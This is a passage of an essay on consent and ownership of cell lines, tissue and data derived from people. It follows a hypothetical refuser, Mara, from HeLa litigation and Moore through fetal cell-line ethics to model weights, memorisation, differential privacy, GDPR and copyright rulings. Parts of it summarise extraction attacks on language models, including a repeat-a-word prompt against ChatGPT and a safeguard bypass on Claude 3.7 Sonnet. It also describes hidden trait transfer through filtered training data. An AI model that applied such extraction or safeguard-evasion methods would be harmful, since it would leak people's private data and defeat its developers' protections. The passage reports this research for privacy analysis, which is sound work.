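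The estate's claim against Ultragenyx is for *unjust enrichment*, which in Maryland requires that the plaintiff conferred a benefit on the defendant, that the defendant knew of it, and that keeping it without paying would be unfair. Ultragenyx took nothing from Lacks, and the estate doesn't say that it did. The company argued that its business was too remote from what happened in 1951. In May 2024 the judge rejected this argument and let the case proceed. At that stage she had to assume that the estate's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the company owes money.

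Her ruling on remoteness matters beyond HeLa. She held that in Maryland, remoteness limits how much profit a defendant must hand over but does not affect whether it is liable. A defendant can be liable without having dealt with the plaintiff or done anything wrong. She contrasted the case with a New York one in which a tyre buyer sued chemical makers for fixing the price of an ingredient. It was nearly impossible there to tell whether any of the buyer's money had reached the defendants, whereas the cells at Ultragenyx all trace back to one woman.

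The judge also held that the benefit Lacks conferred was the cells, not the money Ultragenyx earned with them. The complaint hinted at a bolder theory, that Lacks confers a new benefit each time a cell divides, but the estate's lawyers did not argue it and the judge did not rule on it. The Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights group supporting the estate, similarly called every unpaid use a new injury. On that view, a claim could last as long as the cells do. Maryland normally allows three years to bring such a suit, but out-of-state companies that do business there without registering cannot use that limit as a defence. Ultragenyx argued that this exception is unconstitutional, according to Law360's *Henrietta Lacks Family Still Seeks Justice For Immortal Cells* (2024). In *Lacks v. Ultragenyx Pharmaceutical, Inc*, the judge, Boardman (2025), denied the company's motion for judgment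 and refused to certify an immediate appeal.

### Moore and Catalona: who owns the sample

Boardman did not need to decide whether Lacks still owned her tissue after the surgeon removed it. By her count, California's is the only state supreme court that has directly answered that question, in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990).

In 1976 David Golde, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, recommended removing John Moore's spleen to treat a rare leukaemia. The treatment was sound, but Moore alleged that Golde had already arranged to use part of the spleen for research. Over the next seven years Moore travelled from Seattle for check-ups at which Golde took blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Meanwhile Golde grew a cell line from Moore's white blood cells, the university patented it, and a biotechnology company gave Golde shares and paid for the work. Golde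 did not tell Moore about the research, the patent or the deal with the company.

The court allowed Moore to sue Golde for failing to disclose his interests, because a doctor who asks a patient to agree to treatment must reveal any research or financial interest that might affect medical judgement. But Moore could not sue for *conversion*, the civil wrong of treating someone else's property as one's own. The majority reasoned that he had not expected to get his cells back, that Californian law already restricted what anyone could do with removed tissue, and that the patented line was a product of the researchers' skill and legally distinct from the cells in his body. Because conversion requires no fault, the majority also feared that allowing the claim would hinder research by exposing every laboratory that innocently received a sample to liability. It thought the legislature should decide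 whether patients own their cells.

Two justices wrote objections that still seem strong. Justice Broussard pointed out that the university could have sued for conversion if thieves had stolen the cells from its laboratory, which meant that others could own the cells but Moore could not. Justice Mosk thought the disclosure claim was nearly useless. A patient has to prove that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if told of the surgeon's financial interest, and few people would refuse a necessary operation for that reason. The claim also lets a patient refuse the treatment but not share in the proceeds, and it cannot be brought against companies outside the doctor's practice.

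The law of unjust enrichment fills part of that gap. Boardman relied on an example from the *Restatement*, an influential summary of American law, in which a doctor secretly sells a patient's unusual blood for $25,000. The patient can recover the $25,000 despite having no property claim.

Moore's case would help Mara against someone who already owed her a duty. If her doctor ordered extra scans because he held shares in the developer, she could complain that he hid his financial interest. She would have no claim on the model, for the same reason Moore had none on the patented cell line.

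In *Washington University v. Catalona*, donors who had agreed to give samples later wanted to choose a different recipient. William Catalona, a prostate surgeon in St Louis, had built one of the largest collections of prostate cancer samples. When he moved to Northwestern University in 2003, he wrote to the donors, and about 6,000 men signed forms asking Washington University to send him their samples. The university refused and sued, winning in 2006 and again on appeal in 2007. The judges treated the samples as gifts because the men had signed forms describing a donation to research at the university, which had stored the samples and controlled their use throughout. The donors kept only the rights the forms gave them, chiefly the right to stop taking part. That could include stopping further research on their samples, but not having the samples sent to someone else.

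The result is odd because these men wanted more research, done by the surgeon they had trusted with it. A donor could stop the work but could not have it moved to that surgeon. The courts worried that a collection would lose much of its value if individual donors could move their samples. A university that wants to prevent such transfers could tell donors at the start that samples given to their surgeon will stay with the university if the surgeon leaves.

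### Samples without names

In the United States the question of ownership seldom arises, because researchers can often use a sample without asking anyone. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person whom a researcher interacts with to get data, or about whom the researcher gets identifiable private information. Suppose a hospital has blood left over from a routine test, replaces the patient's name with a code, and withholds the key. The researcher who receives the blood has not met the patient and cannot readily identify them, so the research legally has no human subject and doesn't require consent. An ethics board checks the arrangement and may, but need not, consider what the patient originally agreed to.

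Beskow writes that if Lacks were an American patient today, researchers could still study tissue left over from her care without her consent, though a general admission form might briefly mention the possibility. The hospital would need her consent to take extra tissue for research, and a sensible laboratory would no longer name the cell line after her initials. So if Beskow's account of 1951 is right, most of what happened to Lacks's tissue would still be permissible.

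The rule assumes that removing the name hides the person. Genomes weaken this assumption, because researchers have repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous genetic data. In September 2015 the government proposed treating research on any biological sample as research on a human subject, even if the sample had no name attached, and requiring consent for nearly all of it. A single broad consent to unspecified future studies would have been enough. Officials cited surveys in which people said they wanted to be asked.

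Critics predicted that the proposal would cost lives by delaying research, and that consent would become one more form to sign on admission. Beskow examined the surveys and found no consensus in them. The proposal would have required consent for a nameless tube of blood but not for a nameless medical record, a distinction that is hard to defend because the record may reveal far more about the patient.

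Most people who commented on the proposal opposed this part of it, and the government dropped it from the final rule of January 2017. Officials promised to review regularly what counts as identifiable. They also required new consent forms to tell people whether researchers may remove the identifiers from their samples and reuse them without asking again, whether anyone may profit, and whether donors will share in the profit. The forms give research participants better information, but they don't help a patient whose leftover blood is used, because she never sees one. She can refuse to join one study, and her blood can still be used in another once somebody removes her name. Mara's hospital could treat her scans in the same way.

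### Fetal cell lines

For some cell lines, the people who object are those offered products made with them years later. In 1962 Leonard Hayflick, a biologist in Philadelphia, grew a line called WI-38 from the lungs of a fetus after a legal abortion in Sweden. Nobody asked the woman for permission. The cells stop dividing after about fifty rounds, but Hayflick froze hundreds of vials early on, and manufacturers used the line to make vaccines against rubella and other diseases. In 1973 Frank Graham, working in the Netherlands, created HEK 293 by adding genes from a common virus to fetal kidney cells, which allowed them to divide indefinitely. Graham has said that the fetus could have come from an abortion or a miscarriage. HEK 293 is the usual alternative to HeLa for producing gene therapies, so a company that gave up HeLa out of respect for Lacks might well switch to another line of doubtful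 origin.

For Catholic objectors, the original wrong is the abortion, and the woman's lack of consent is secondary. People who think abortion is permissible may object only that nobody asked her. Both groups have to decide how much responsibility a parent at a clinic bears decades later.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body, gave a detailed answer in 2005, based on the traditional theory of cooperation in wrongdoing. *Formal* cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's intention, and is always wrong. *Material* cooperation means contributing without sharing the intention, and its seriousness depends on how close the contribution is to the wrong and how good the reason for it is. The Academy judged companies that make and market the vaccines more severely than the doctors and parents who use them, whose cooperation it called very remote. It said doctors and parents should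 use alternatives where these exist and press for them where they don't. Without an alternative, they could use the vaccines for the time being if refusing would put children or the wider population, including pregnant women, at serious risk.

In December 2020 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's office for doctrine, applied this to Covid-19. It said Catholics could accept vaccines whose makers had used fetal lines in research or production when no irreproachable vaccine was available. It reasoned that the duty to avoid remote cooperation does not apply when the danger is grave, and that accepting the vaccine does not imply approval of abortion. The office also said vaccination should be voluntary and urged companies and governments to develop vaccines that do not raise this problem.

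Bishop Athanasius Schneider and several other churchmen had rejected this reasoning in a statement days earlier. They accepted the theory of cooperation in general but held that abortion is so grave that no link to it, however remote, is acceptable. This implies that distance never weakens responsibility for the worst wrongs, a rule that would seem to apply also to much else in medicine and to land once seized by massacre. Few people could live by it. *Data Hazards* also disregards distance, attaching the warning "Lacks Informed Consent" to any work on HeLa cells, however recent, but it does not tell researchers to stop.

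The theologian Cathleen Kaveny had criticised the theory on different grounds in 2000. Cooperation means helping a wrong to happen, and nobody can help with a wrong that is already over. Kaveny called the later user's problem *appropriation*, which means using the products of someone else's wrong for one's own purposes. The questions are then whether that use amounts to endorsing the wrong and how it affects the user's character. This fits the cases better, because a parent who vaccinates a child today cannot have contributed to an abortion in 1962.

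The passage of time also seems to matter little in these arguments. The permission given in 2005 was based on the danger to health and the lack of alternatives, and the objection to manufacturers was based partly on the fear that demand for the products might lead to more abortions for the same purpose. In 2020 and 2021, the American bishops also distinguished between vaccines by how their makers used fetal lines. They preferred the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, whose makers had used HEK 293 only for tests, to those from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, who needed fetal lines to manufacture every dose.

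### Stem cell lines today

Researchers now also make cell lines from living patients who have signed a consent form. They take skin or blood cells and reprogram them into *induced pluripotent stem cells* (iPSCs), which can grow into almost any tissue. A laboratory can turn a patient's skin cells into nerve cells that carry the patient's mutation and test drugs on them. For *From consent to participatory governance* (2026), Bührman, Geille and colleagues interviewed 17 researchers, clinicians, patient representatives and other experts, most of them in Europe, about how consent works for such lines in rare neurological diseases.

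The experts disagreed about what consent forms should say. Patient representatives wanted the form to state the purpose of the study and any sharing with companies, while a data expert advised against even naming the disease, so that the consent would also cover later projects. They also disagreed about what existing forms meant. One thought that paying a company to screen drugs on the cells counted as commercial use, while another thought that commercial use began only when someone sold the cells or products made from them. A donor who ticked "no commercial use" could not have known which meaning applied.

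Many donors are children, whose parents consent for them. Several interviewees thought researchers should ask again when the child grows up or the use changes, but none knew of a standard procedure for doing so. Some were reluctant to contact donors, partly because they feared donors would withdraw, and some had no contact details. One researcher described the separation between clinic and laboratory as "Doctors see patients, researchers see cells." Researchers often don't know exactly what the patient signed. Some therefore refuse to share any lines, so unclear consent forms can also block uses that a donor would have welcomed.

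When a donor withdraws, a bank can destroy its own vials, stop sending out new ones and ask recipients to do the same, but it can't retrieve cells that another laboratory has already used or turned into something else. Biobanks often let donors choose between several levels of withdrawal. The researchers' fear of asking again may come partly from knowing that a donor who wants to withdraw completely may learn that she can't. Telling her before she gives the sample would be more honest.

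### How far a model resembles a cell line

| | Cell line | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Who it comes from | One person | Usually very many people, but sometimes mainly one, as with a synthetic voice |
| What it keeps | Almost the whole genome, in every cell | A diffuse trace, and sometimes passages or images it can reproduce |
| How it spreads | By growth, with small changes over time | By exact copying of a file |
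| Can the maker recall it? | Not after sharing it | Yes, if the weights stay on the developer's computers; no, if anyone can download them |
| What if the person's material had been missing? | No line | Usually a nearly identical model |
| Does it need more people? | No | Later versions usually use new data |

The first difference weakens most individual claims. The judge in Maryland could trace Ultragenyx's cells to Henrietta Lacks, whereas a person whose posts were among billions of pages is closer to the tyre buyer in New York. If a developer earned $1 billion in profit from a model and a court divided all of it equally among 100 million contributors, each would get $10, too little for anyone to sue over alone. This is a reason to handle such claims collectively, through a group lawsuit or a levy, but it doesn't make the taking harmless. A voice model fine-tuned on twenty hours of Mara's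 broadcasts, however, comes from her as plainly as HeLa comes from Lacks, and a company that knowingly sells it could face a similar claim.

The trace a person leaves matters for privacy. Anyone with a vial of HeLa cells can read Lacks's genome, which is why her family wanted a say over the sequence. Someone with a copy of a large model usually cannot look up what it learned from one person, though a determined user can sometimes extract passages it memorised. How much must be extractable before the weights count as personal data is a separate legal question. In a voice model the trace is hardly diffuse, because the model is built to reproduce the speaker's voice.

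Most commercial models are easier to recall than cell lines, which helps the person who refused. Gey could not have called back HeLa by the time anyone thought of asking Lacks's family, but a company that runs its assistant on its own computers can switch it off or restrict what it does in a day. The company therefore has less excuse to say that it is too late. Models whose weights anyone can download cannot be recalled, and developers know this before they publish them.

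Cell lines and models also differ in whether one person can be removed. Nobody can take Lacks out of HeLa, because nothing would be left. A developer can retrain without Mara's recordings and get almost the same general speech model, though retraining costs money. Her recordings are a small share of the training data, which weakens her claim on the product but also means the developer can't say it needed them.

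The last difference concerns the people who use a model. The Vatican could treat the use of WI-38 as remote partly because nobody needs another fetus to go on using it. AI developers keep collecting data, so someone who pays for an assistant built from recordings that people had refused to give may help fund the next collection. In Kaveny's terms, that customer may be cooperating as well as appropriating. The other half of the Vatican's permission also applies less often, because going without a particular assistant is rarely a grave danger and developers can often license recordings from people who agreed. Where the assistant does help patients and no better-sourced one exists, a clinic is in a position like that of the parents in 2005. The Academy advised them to use the product for now while pressing for an alternative, and that seems about right for the clinic too.

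## Model weights and other representations derived from a person's data

Henrietta Lacks's cells contain nearly her whole genome, so nobody doubts that they come from her. The things developers compute from a person's data vary much more, from some that are as informative as the original to others in which nobody could find a trace of the person. From least to most processed, the main kinds are a copy of the data, an extracted feature such as a risk score, a face or voice template, an embedding of a text, the weights of a model, a second model distilled from the first, and synthetic data.

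Four tests help to decide whether a refusal still covers one of these:

- *Recovery.* Can somebody get the original data back out of it?
- *Identification.* Can somebody tell that it concerns her?
- *Difference.* Would it be noticeably different if her data had been missing?
- *Function.* Can it do to her what the original could have done, such as disclose an illness or speak in her voice?

The tests matter to different people. Someone who cares about privacy will ask about recovery and identification, someone who wants control over how others represent her will ask about function, and someone who rejects the whole project will ask about difference. (Property depends on who made the thing, which none of the tests measures.)

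| | Recovery | Identification | Difference | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Yes | Yes, and often even without a name | Yes | Yes |
| Extracted feature | No | If someone keeps it with her name or other details | Yes | For some purposes |
| Face or voice template | A likeness, but not what she said | Yes, that is its purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding of a text | Often, if the text is short | If the text points to her | Yes | Yes, if the text comes back out |
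| Weights of a general model | For a small share of the data | Sometimes | Hardly | Rarely |
| Weights fine-tuned on her | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled model | Only what the first model gives away | Only if the first model's answers point to her | No more than in the first model | Yes, if it learns the relevant skill |
| Synthetic data | Sometimes, if the generator copies | Mainly for unusual people | Hardly, unless the source group was small | Rarely |

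### Copies, features, templates and embeddings

Converting a recording to another file format or cutting it into slices leaves a copy that meets all four tests. Removing the name from a scan affects only identification, and does not always prevent it, as the matched chest X-rays showed.

Suppose a clinic's software reduced Mara's medical file to a risk score of 48 per cent. Nobody could rebuild the file from that number, but an insurer who had it next to her name wouldn't need the file. The test of what her refusal covers therefore can't only be whether the original data can be recovered.

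A voice template is an embedding made for recognising people. A bank's phone system, for example, accepts a caller if the embedding of the new call is close enough to the stored one. Mara's template doesn't reveal what she said on air, but it can be used to pick her out of a million calls. Templates can also reveal more than their makers intend. In 2018 Guangcan Mai and colleagues trained a network to turn face templates into pictures. A recognition system set to let through one impostor in a thousand accepted about 95 per cent of the rebuilt faces when it compared them with the original photos, and 58 per cent when it compared them with other photos of the same people. In a draft policy on research data, NIH (2025) proposes to protect face and voice templates in the same way as facial images.

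Text embeddings record roughly what a passage means, so that a search engine can find similar ones. The original text can sometimes be recovered from them, although they look even more anonymous. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of short texts exactly, using a program that guessed a text, embedded the guess, compared the result with the target embedding and revised the guess. The texts were only 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and longer passages are harder to recover. Still, a hospital that stores embeddings of sentences from patients' notes should guard them about as carefully as the notes.

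A refusal should therefore cover a derived representation if somebody can recover the data from it or if it can affect the person in the ways the data could. Either usually requires that somebody can link the representation to the person, since a score that nobody can connect with Mara can't raise her premiums. The fact that a representation would be different without someone's data is a weaker reason on its own. If 50,000 patients have an average blood pressure of 130 and Mara's is 180, leaving her out lowers the average by 0.001, and it would be strange to call the average hers. But if she is the only one of the 50,000 with a certain disease, whatever a formula has learned about that disease comes from her.

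### What a model memorises

If a passage appears hundreds of times in the training data, training can push the probability of each correct next token close to 1, and the model will then reproduce the passage. Researchers test for this *memorisation* by giving the model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it continues it word for word.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and picked out 1,800 outputs that looked memorised, of which 604 matched the training data word for word. One gave a real person's name, address and phone number, and some matched passages had appeared in only one training document. A year later Carlini and others showed that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete at least 1 per cent of its training text exactly. Models memorised more when they were larger, when a passage appeared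 more often and when the prompt was longer.

In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. For about $200 they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of copied text, and about 17 per cent of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal details.

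Later studies used whole books. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, 50 tokens of a book at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. That probability was above one half for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. To reach one half over 50 tokens, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 0.986 on average. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues got around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extracted about 96 per cent of the same novel nearly word for word. They extracted only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1.

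A famous novel is the worst case for memorisation, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. A model would probably not memorise Mara's medical file if the file appeared only once in the training data, but this isn't certain, since GPT-2 reproduced passages that appeared in only one of its training documents. These experiments also measure only what a particular attack extracts, so a failed attack doesn't show that the model memorised nothing.

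### Differential privacy

Developers can limit memorisation in advance. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee about a training procedure, namely that its results would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. The formal condition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here D is a dataset that includes Mara, and D′ is the same dataset without her. The condition must also hold with the two swapped. M is the training procedure, which is partly random, so it can produce a different model on each run. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would output Mara's phone number. Epsilon (ε) limits how much her data can change the probability of such a result, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceeding that limit.

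Suppose that without Mara's data there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a model that gives out her number by a lucky guess. With ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so including her data raises the chance to at most 1.1 in 10,000. With ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981, and the upper limit is about 30 per cent. The real risk is usually much lower than these limits, but at ε = 8 the guarantee by itself gives Mara very little protection.

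To guarantee differential privacy, a developer limits how far any single example can move the weights and adds random noise to every training step. The noise that hides one person's data also obscures rare but real patterns, so the model performs worse. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, trained with ε = 2 (a factor of about 7.4). Google estimated that models trained this way perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

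How well differential privacy protects a person also depends on what counts as one example. Google's guarantee covers a stretch of 1,024 tokens, and a person may have written thousands of such stretches. If a developer guarantees ε = 0.1 for each radio programme and Mara made 2,000 programmes, the guarantee for her as a person is only ε = 200, and e^200 is a number with 87 digits. A company that advertises differential privacy should therefore say whether the guarantee covers a passage, a file or a person.

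### Does a tiny influence end the duty?

A strong guarantee for the whole person would put Mara's data close to failing every test. A developer might conclude that it can then ignore her refusal:

1. A refusal protects a person against what the use of her data may do to her.
2. With a small ε for each person, hardly anything happens to her because of her data.
3. So the refusal has nothing left to protect, and the developer may use the data.

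The first premise is incomplete. A hospital clerk who reads Mara's file out of curiosity, tells nobody and soon forgets it has done her no harm, but has still breached her confidentiality. The developer, too, has to copy and store the file before adding noise, and in the meantime staff can read it and thieves can steal it. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect people's answers to the 2020 census, but its right to collect those answers came from the law requiring people to respond, not from differential privacy.

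As with her recordings in a general speech model, the developer can't claim it needed data that make so little difference. It may answer that it can't leave everyone out, but that is a reason to persuade enough people to agree.

A clinic that uses a finished model with a small ε discloses nothing of Mara's and does not imitate her. It may still reward a company that took her file, which again raises the problem of complicity, but it owes her little else. So when her file has only a tiny influence on the model, most of the harm is removed, along with most of what later users would have owed her, but the developer still has a duty to leave her file alone.

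### The American rule for models trained on genomes

NIH restricts generative models trained on genomes from its restricted databases without requiring proof that the models leak data. As with the HeLa data, researchers have to apply for access to these genomes, and the terms forbid them to pass on the data or anything derived from it. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, an NIH notice of 28 March 2025, classifies generative models trained on these genomes, including their parameters, as "Data Derivatives". Researchers may still train such models if NIH approves the project. They may share them only with collaborators who also have approval, and must not keep them after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project. Pasting the data into a public chatbot also breaks the rules.

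Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described this as a temporary pause. The agency explained that models may memorise and leak their training data, and asked for suggestions by 16 July 2025 on how to prevent this. The broader draft policy on research data followed in December, with comments open until 18 March 2026. In August 2026 the original notice still listed no replacement, so the temporary rule had lasted more than a year.

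The rule treats a model with a strict privacy guarantee the same as one that reproduces whole genomes. Deleting a model at the end of a project also makes it harder for other scientists to check the work. But caution makes sense, because a genome stays informative for a lifetime and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. The ban on sharing would be easier to justify if it exempted models that pass a stated test.

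NIH's draft suggests what an exception might look like. Geneticists use *imputation servers* to fill gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing the data with a panel built from many other people's genomes. Users upload data and get results without seeing the panel. NIH asked for comments on letting approved researchers run such servers if the researchers protect the panel from attack and a federal agency funds or operates the server. A developer could similarly let people question a generative model without releasing its weights. This would stop people from copying the model, though they could still try to extract data through their questions.

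### Whether weights count as personal data

European privacy law covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information about someone, that person has rights over the model itself, and even a company that only stores the model has duties towards them. If the weights contain none, the person's rights cover only the training data and the system's inputs and outputs.

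The Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) defends the second view in detail. It explains that a language model splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments ("M", "ia", "Mü", "ller") and learns only which fragments tend to follow which. In the cases that the EU's top court has decided, personal data pointed to a particular person, as an exam script or a car's identification number does, but a fragment does not. According to the regulator, extraction attacks don't change this, because the law counts only lawful means of identification that take reasonable effort, and attackers need skill, money and access to the training data to check their results. On this view, nobody can demand correction or erasure inside the model, and a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

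The argument about fragments would also imply that a text file of Mara's diagnosis contains no personal data, since none of its letters identifies anyone on its own. Hamburg's regulator adds that no key can restore the whole training set from the weights, but Mara has a complaint even if only her own record comes out. Extraction can also take little effort. The attack on ChatGPT cost about $200, and someone who gets a phone number out of a chatbot can check it by dialling. The regulator is right that a model can invent a sentence about a Mia Müller that happens to be true of someone. It also cites the Danish authority, which compares a model to a statistical report. That comparison suits a model with a strong privacy guarantee much better than one that reproduces novels.

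Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different view. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal them. Regulators should treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of getting such data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. They must decide case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A generative model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice can never be anonymous, so such a model made from Mara's broadcasts would count as her personal data.

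Other views fall between these two or close to the EDPB's. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that all language models memorise some of their training data, so the GDPR can still apply after training. Germany's federal commissioner likewise stated, when opening a consultation on AI models, that they can reproduce personal information verbatim (BfDI, 2025). The law firm VISCHER offers a compromise in *Language models with and without personal data*, arguing that a model contains only the few personal data it has memorised and that the prompt works like a key to them. Whether anyone is likely to use that key depends on the application. This seems the best description of a large general model, although it makes the legal status of the same file depend on who has it.

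The EDPB also considered models trained unlawfully. If personal data remain in such a model, another company that wants to use it should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, so the earlier breach does not affect its later use. A developer who ignored Mara's refusal could therefore keep the product, unless a regulator dealing with the training orders otherwise.

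In a report of 8 October 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) addressed whether models can contain personal data. The report followed two years of scrutiny in which ten developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made or promised changes (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data protection changes from 10 AI developers, turns to agents*). The ICO thinks that current training practices still make it hard to comply with the law and has raised this with the government. It pointed to growing evidence that outsiders can extract training data, which may include e-mail signatures and passwords (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). Developers must show that their safeguards materially reduce this risk.

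Jameson's *Mind the gap* compares the two regulators on five topics, including personal data in models, and finds that they broadly agree but differ on practical detail, paperwork and sensitive data. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping would sometimes tolerate health information that a developer collected by accident. One condition is that the developer takes measures to stop it from spreading, so in practice it also matters legally whether the information can be recovered from the model.

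A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on a licence alone to meet such duties. The ICO told developers in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) that licences and terms of use give assurance only if the developer can show that the companies using the model comply with them.

### Song lyrics and photographs

Two courts have considered whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. These are copyright cases, so the claim belongs to whoever holds the rights. For Mara's broadcasts, that may be the station, regardless of what she told the developer.

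In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided in London on 4 November 2025, the photo agency Getty argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that the training happened in Britain. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not, because they did not store or reproduce the photographs. In December the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

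A week after the London ruling, a Munich court decided the other way in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT produced protected lyrics in response to simple prompts, according to CMS. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular training data. The court found that the models contained the lyrics and could output them. It treated both the memorised lyrics and ChatGPT's answers as reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The court held that the EU's exception for text and data mining covered assembling the training data but not the training itself. It accepted that removing data from a finished model is hard but still put the burden on the provider, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. An appeal is pending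 at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that this stretches the meaning of "reproduction" and undermines the data-mining exception. That seems right if any statistical trace counts as a copy, but the Munich case concerned lyrics that ChatGPT produced on request. The two judgments conflict less than they appear to. In London nobody showed that Getty's photographs could be recovered from the weights, while GEMA could point to the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Both courts could have used the recovery test and reached the results they did. The Munich finding is harder to reconcile with the Hamburg regulator's claim that a language model doesn't store texts.

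### Distilled models and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a finished model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to answer in the same way. The student isn't trained on the original data, so it learns about Mara only from the teacher's answers. If the teacher can speak in her voice and the developer prompts it to, the student learns to do it too. If her programmes were a tiny part of the teacher's training data, the student will learn even less from them than the teacher did.

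Checking a model's answers for traces of a person may not be enough to keep those traces out of another model trained on the answers. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers and filtered out anything that alluded to owls. A second model trained on the numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. The effect disappeared when the two models had started from different base models. The experiment tested preferences, which are simpler than private facts, but it shows that a person reading training data can't see everything a model may learn from it.

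A developer can also publish or sell what a model generates. A hospital, for example, can train a generator on its records and release synthetic data, such as a table of invented patients. Releasing synthetic data often protects people better than removing names from the real records, but not always. In 2022 Theresa Stadler and colleagues found that attackers could still tell whether certain unusual patients had been in the original data. Methods that prevented this also made the synthetic data less useful.

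Someone who has refused may also be unable to trace how their data were used. For example, one company trains a speech model on old radio programmes, including Mara's. A second uses the model to generate 100,000 hours of speech by invented speakers, and a third buys the recordings to build an assistant. The third company can truthfully advertise that it used no real person's voice. If Mara asks what it holds on her, it will find nothing. The check that the EDPB expects of a company using somebody else's model also offers little help if the recordings contain no personal data.

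Whether the lost trail matters depends on why Mara refused. If she fears that one of the invented voices will sound like hers, she doesn't need the trail, because the company can compare their templates with a template of her voice, if she is willing to supply a recording. If she objects to contributing at all, only records can help her. Each synthetic dataset would need a note naming the model that generated it and that model's sources, and one missing note would break the chain. After several steps, her contribution will usually be so small that her claim is weak anyway. Synthetic data is more suspect when a developer turns to it because someone said no. If the developer uses the old speech model to imitate Mara, it is still using her recordings to get what she declined to give, even if it calls the result synthetic.

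### When developers object to copying

AI companies themselves object when others train on their models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee. Both companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

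A student model doesn't contain the teacher's weights, and nobody can recover them from it. The companies complain that the student would have been worse without the teacher (the test of difference) and can now do much of the same work (the test of function). But when a songwriter complains about training, the usual answer is the one OpenAI gave in Munich, that the model stores no copies. If that were enough to dismiss the songwriter's complaint, it would also be enough to dismiss Anthropic's.

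The companies' reply is that the distillers lied to open their accounts and broke terms they had accepted, while a web crawler copies pages that anyone may read. A student model also takes a great deal from one teacher model, whereas a single web page adds almost nothing to a large model. Anthropic adds that copied models may lack its safeguards against dangerous uses, and that a company can legitimately distill its own models.

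The point about safeguards is separate, because it would apply even if Anthropic had agreed to the copying. The other points are fair, but they help developers less than they might hope. Complaining about broken terms implies that permission matters even when nobody can recover a copy, and a website notice that forbids AI training also withholds permission, though the crawler never clicked "accept". If the amount taken is what counts, the author of a single web page has little claim, but web authors as a group have a strong one, because there would be no model without them. Mara, with twenty hours of her speech in a voice model, could make the same claim on her own.

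## Data about a refuser that comes from relatives, contacts and groups

A company can learn from other people what a person declined to tell it. Mara's brother can share his genetic test, a friend can hand over her messages, and data about strangers with similar habits can reveal hers. Iceland is the best place to see how far a refusal covers such information, because a company there tried to study almost the whole population, including people who had never agreed.

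### Iceland's Health Sector Database

In 1996 the neurologist Kári Stefánsson co-founded deCODE Genetics to look for genes that contribute to disease. Iceland suited the work because it had about 270,000 people, thorough medical files and family trees going back centuries. According to *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement* (Gertz, 2004), Stefánsson wrote the first draft of the law that the company needed. Parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act in December 1998, and deCODE received an exclusive licence in January 2000. The company could collect the medical records of every Icelander, living or dead, from any hospital or doctor willing to supply them, and link the records to family trees and genetic data.

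The Act presumed consent to the use of medical records, though deCODE promised to ask before it took anyone's blood. People who wanted their records left out had to fill in a form, and Lewis reports in *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object* that about 9,000 had done so by June 1999. Gertz describes an interview with a flight attendant who preferred that nobody, herself included, find out whether she was likely to have a fatal heart attack in middle age. She never sent in the form because the whole thing "seemed a bit unreal".

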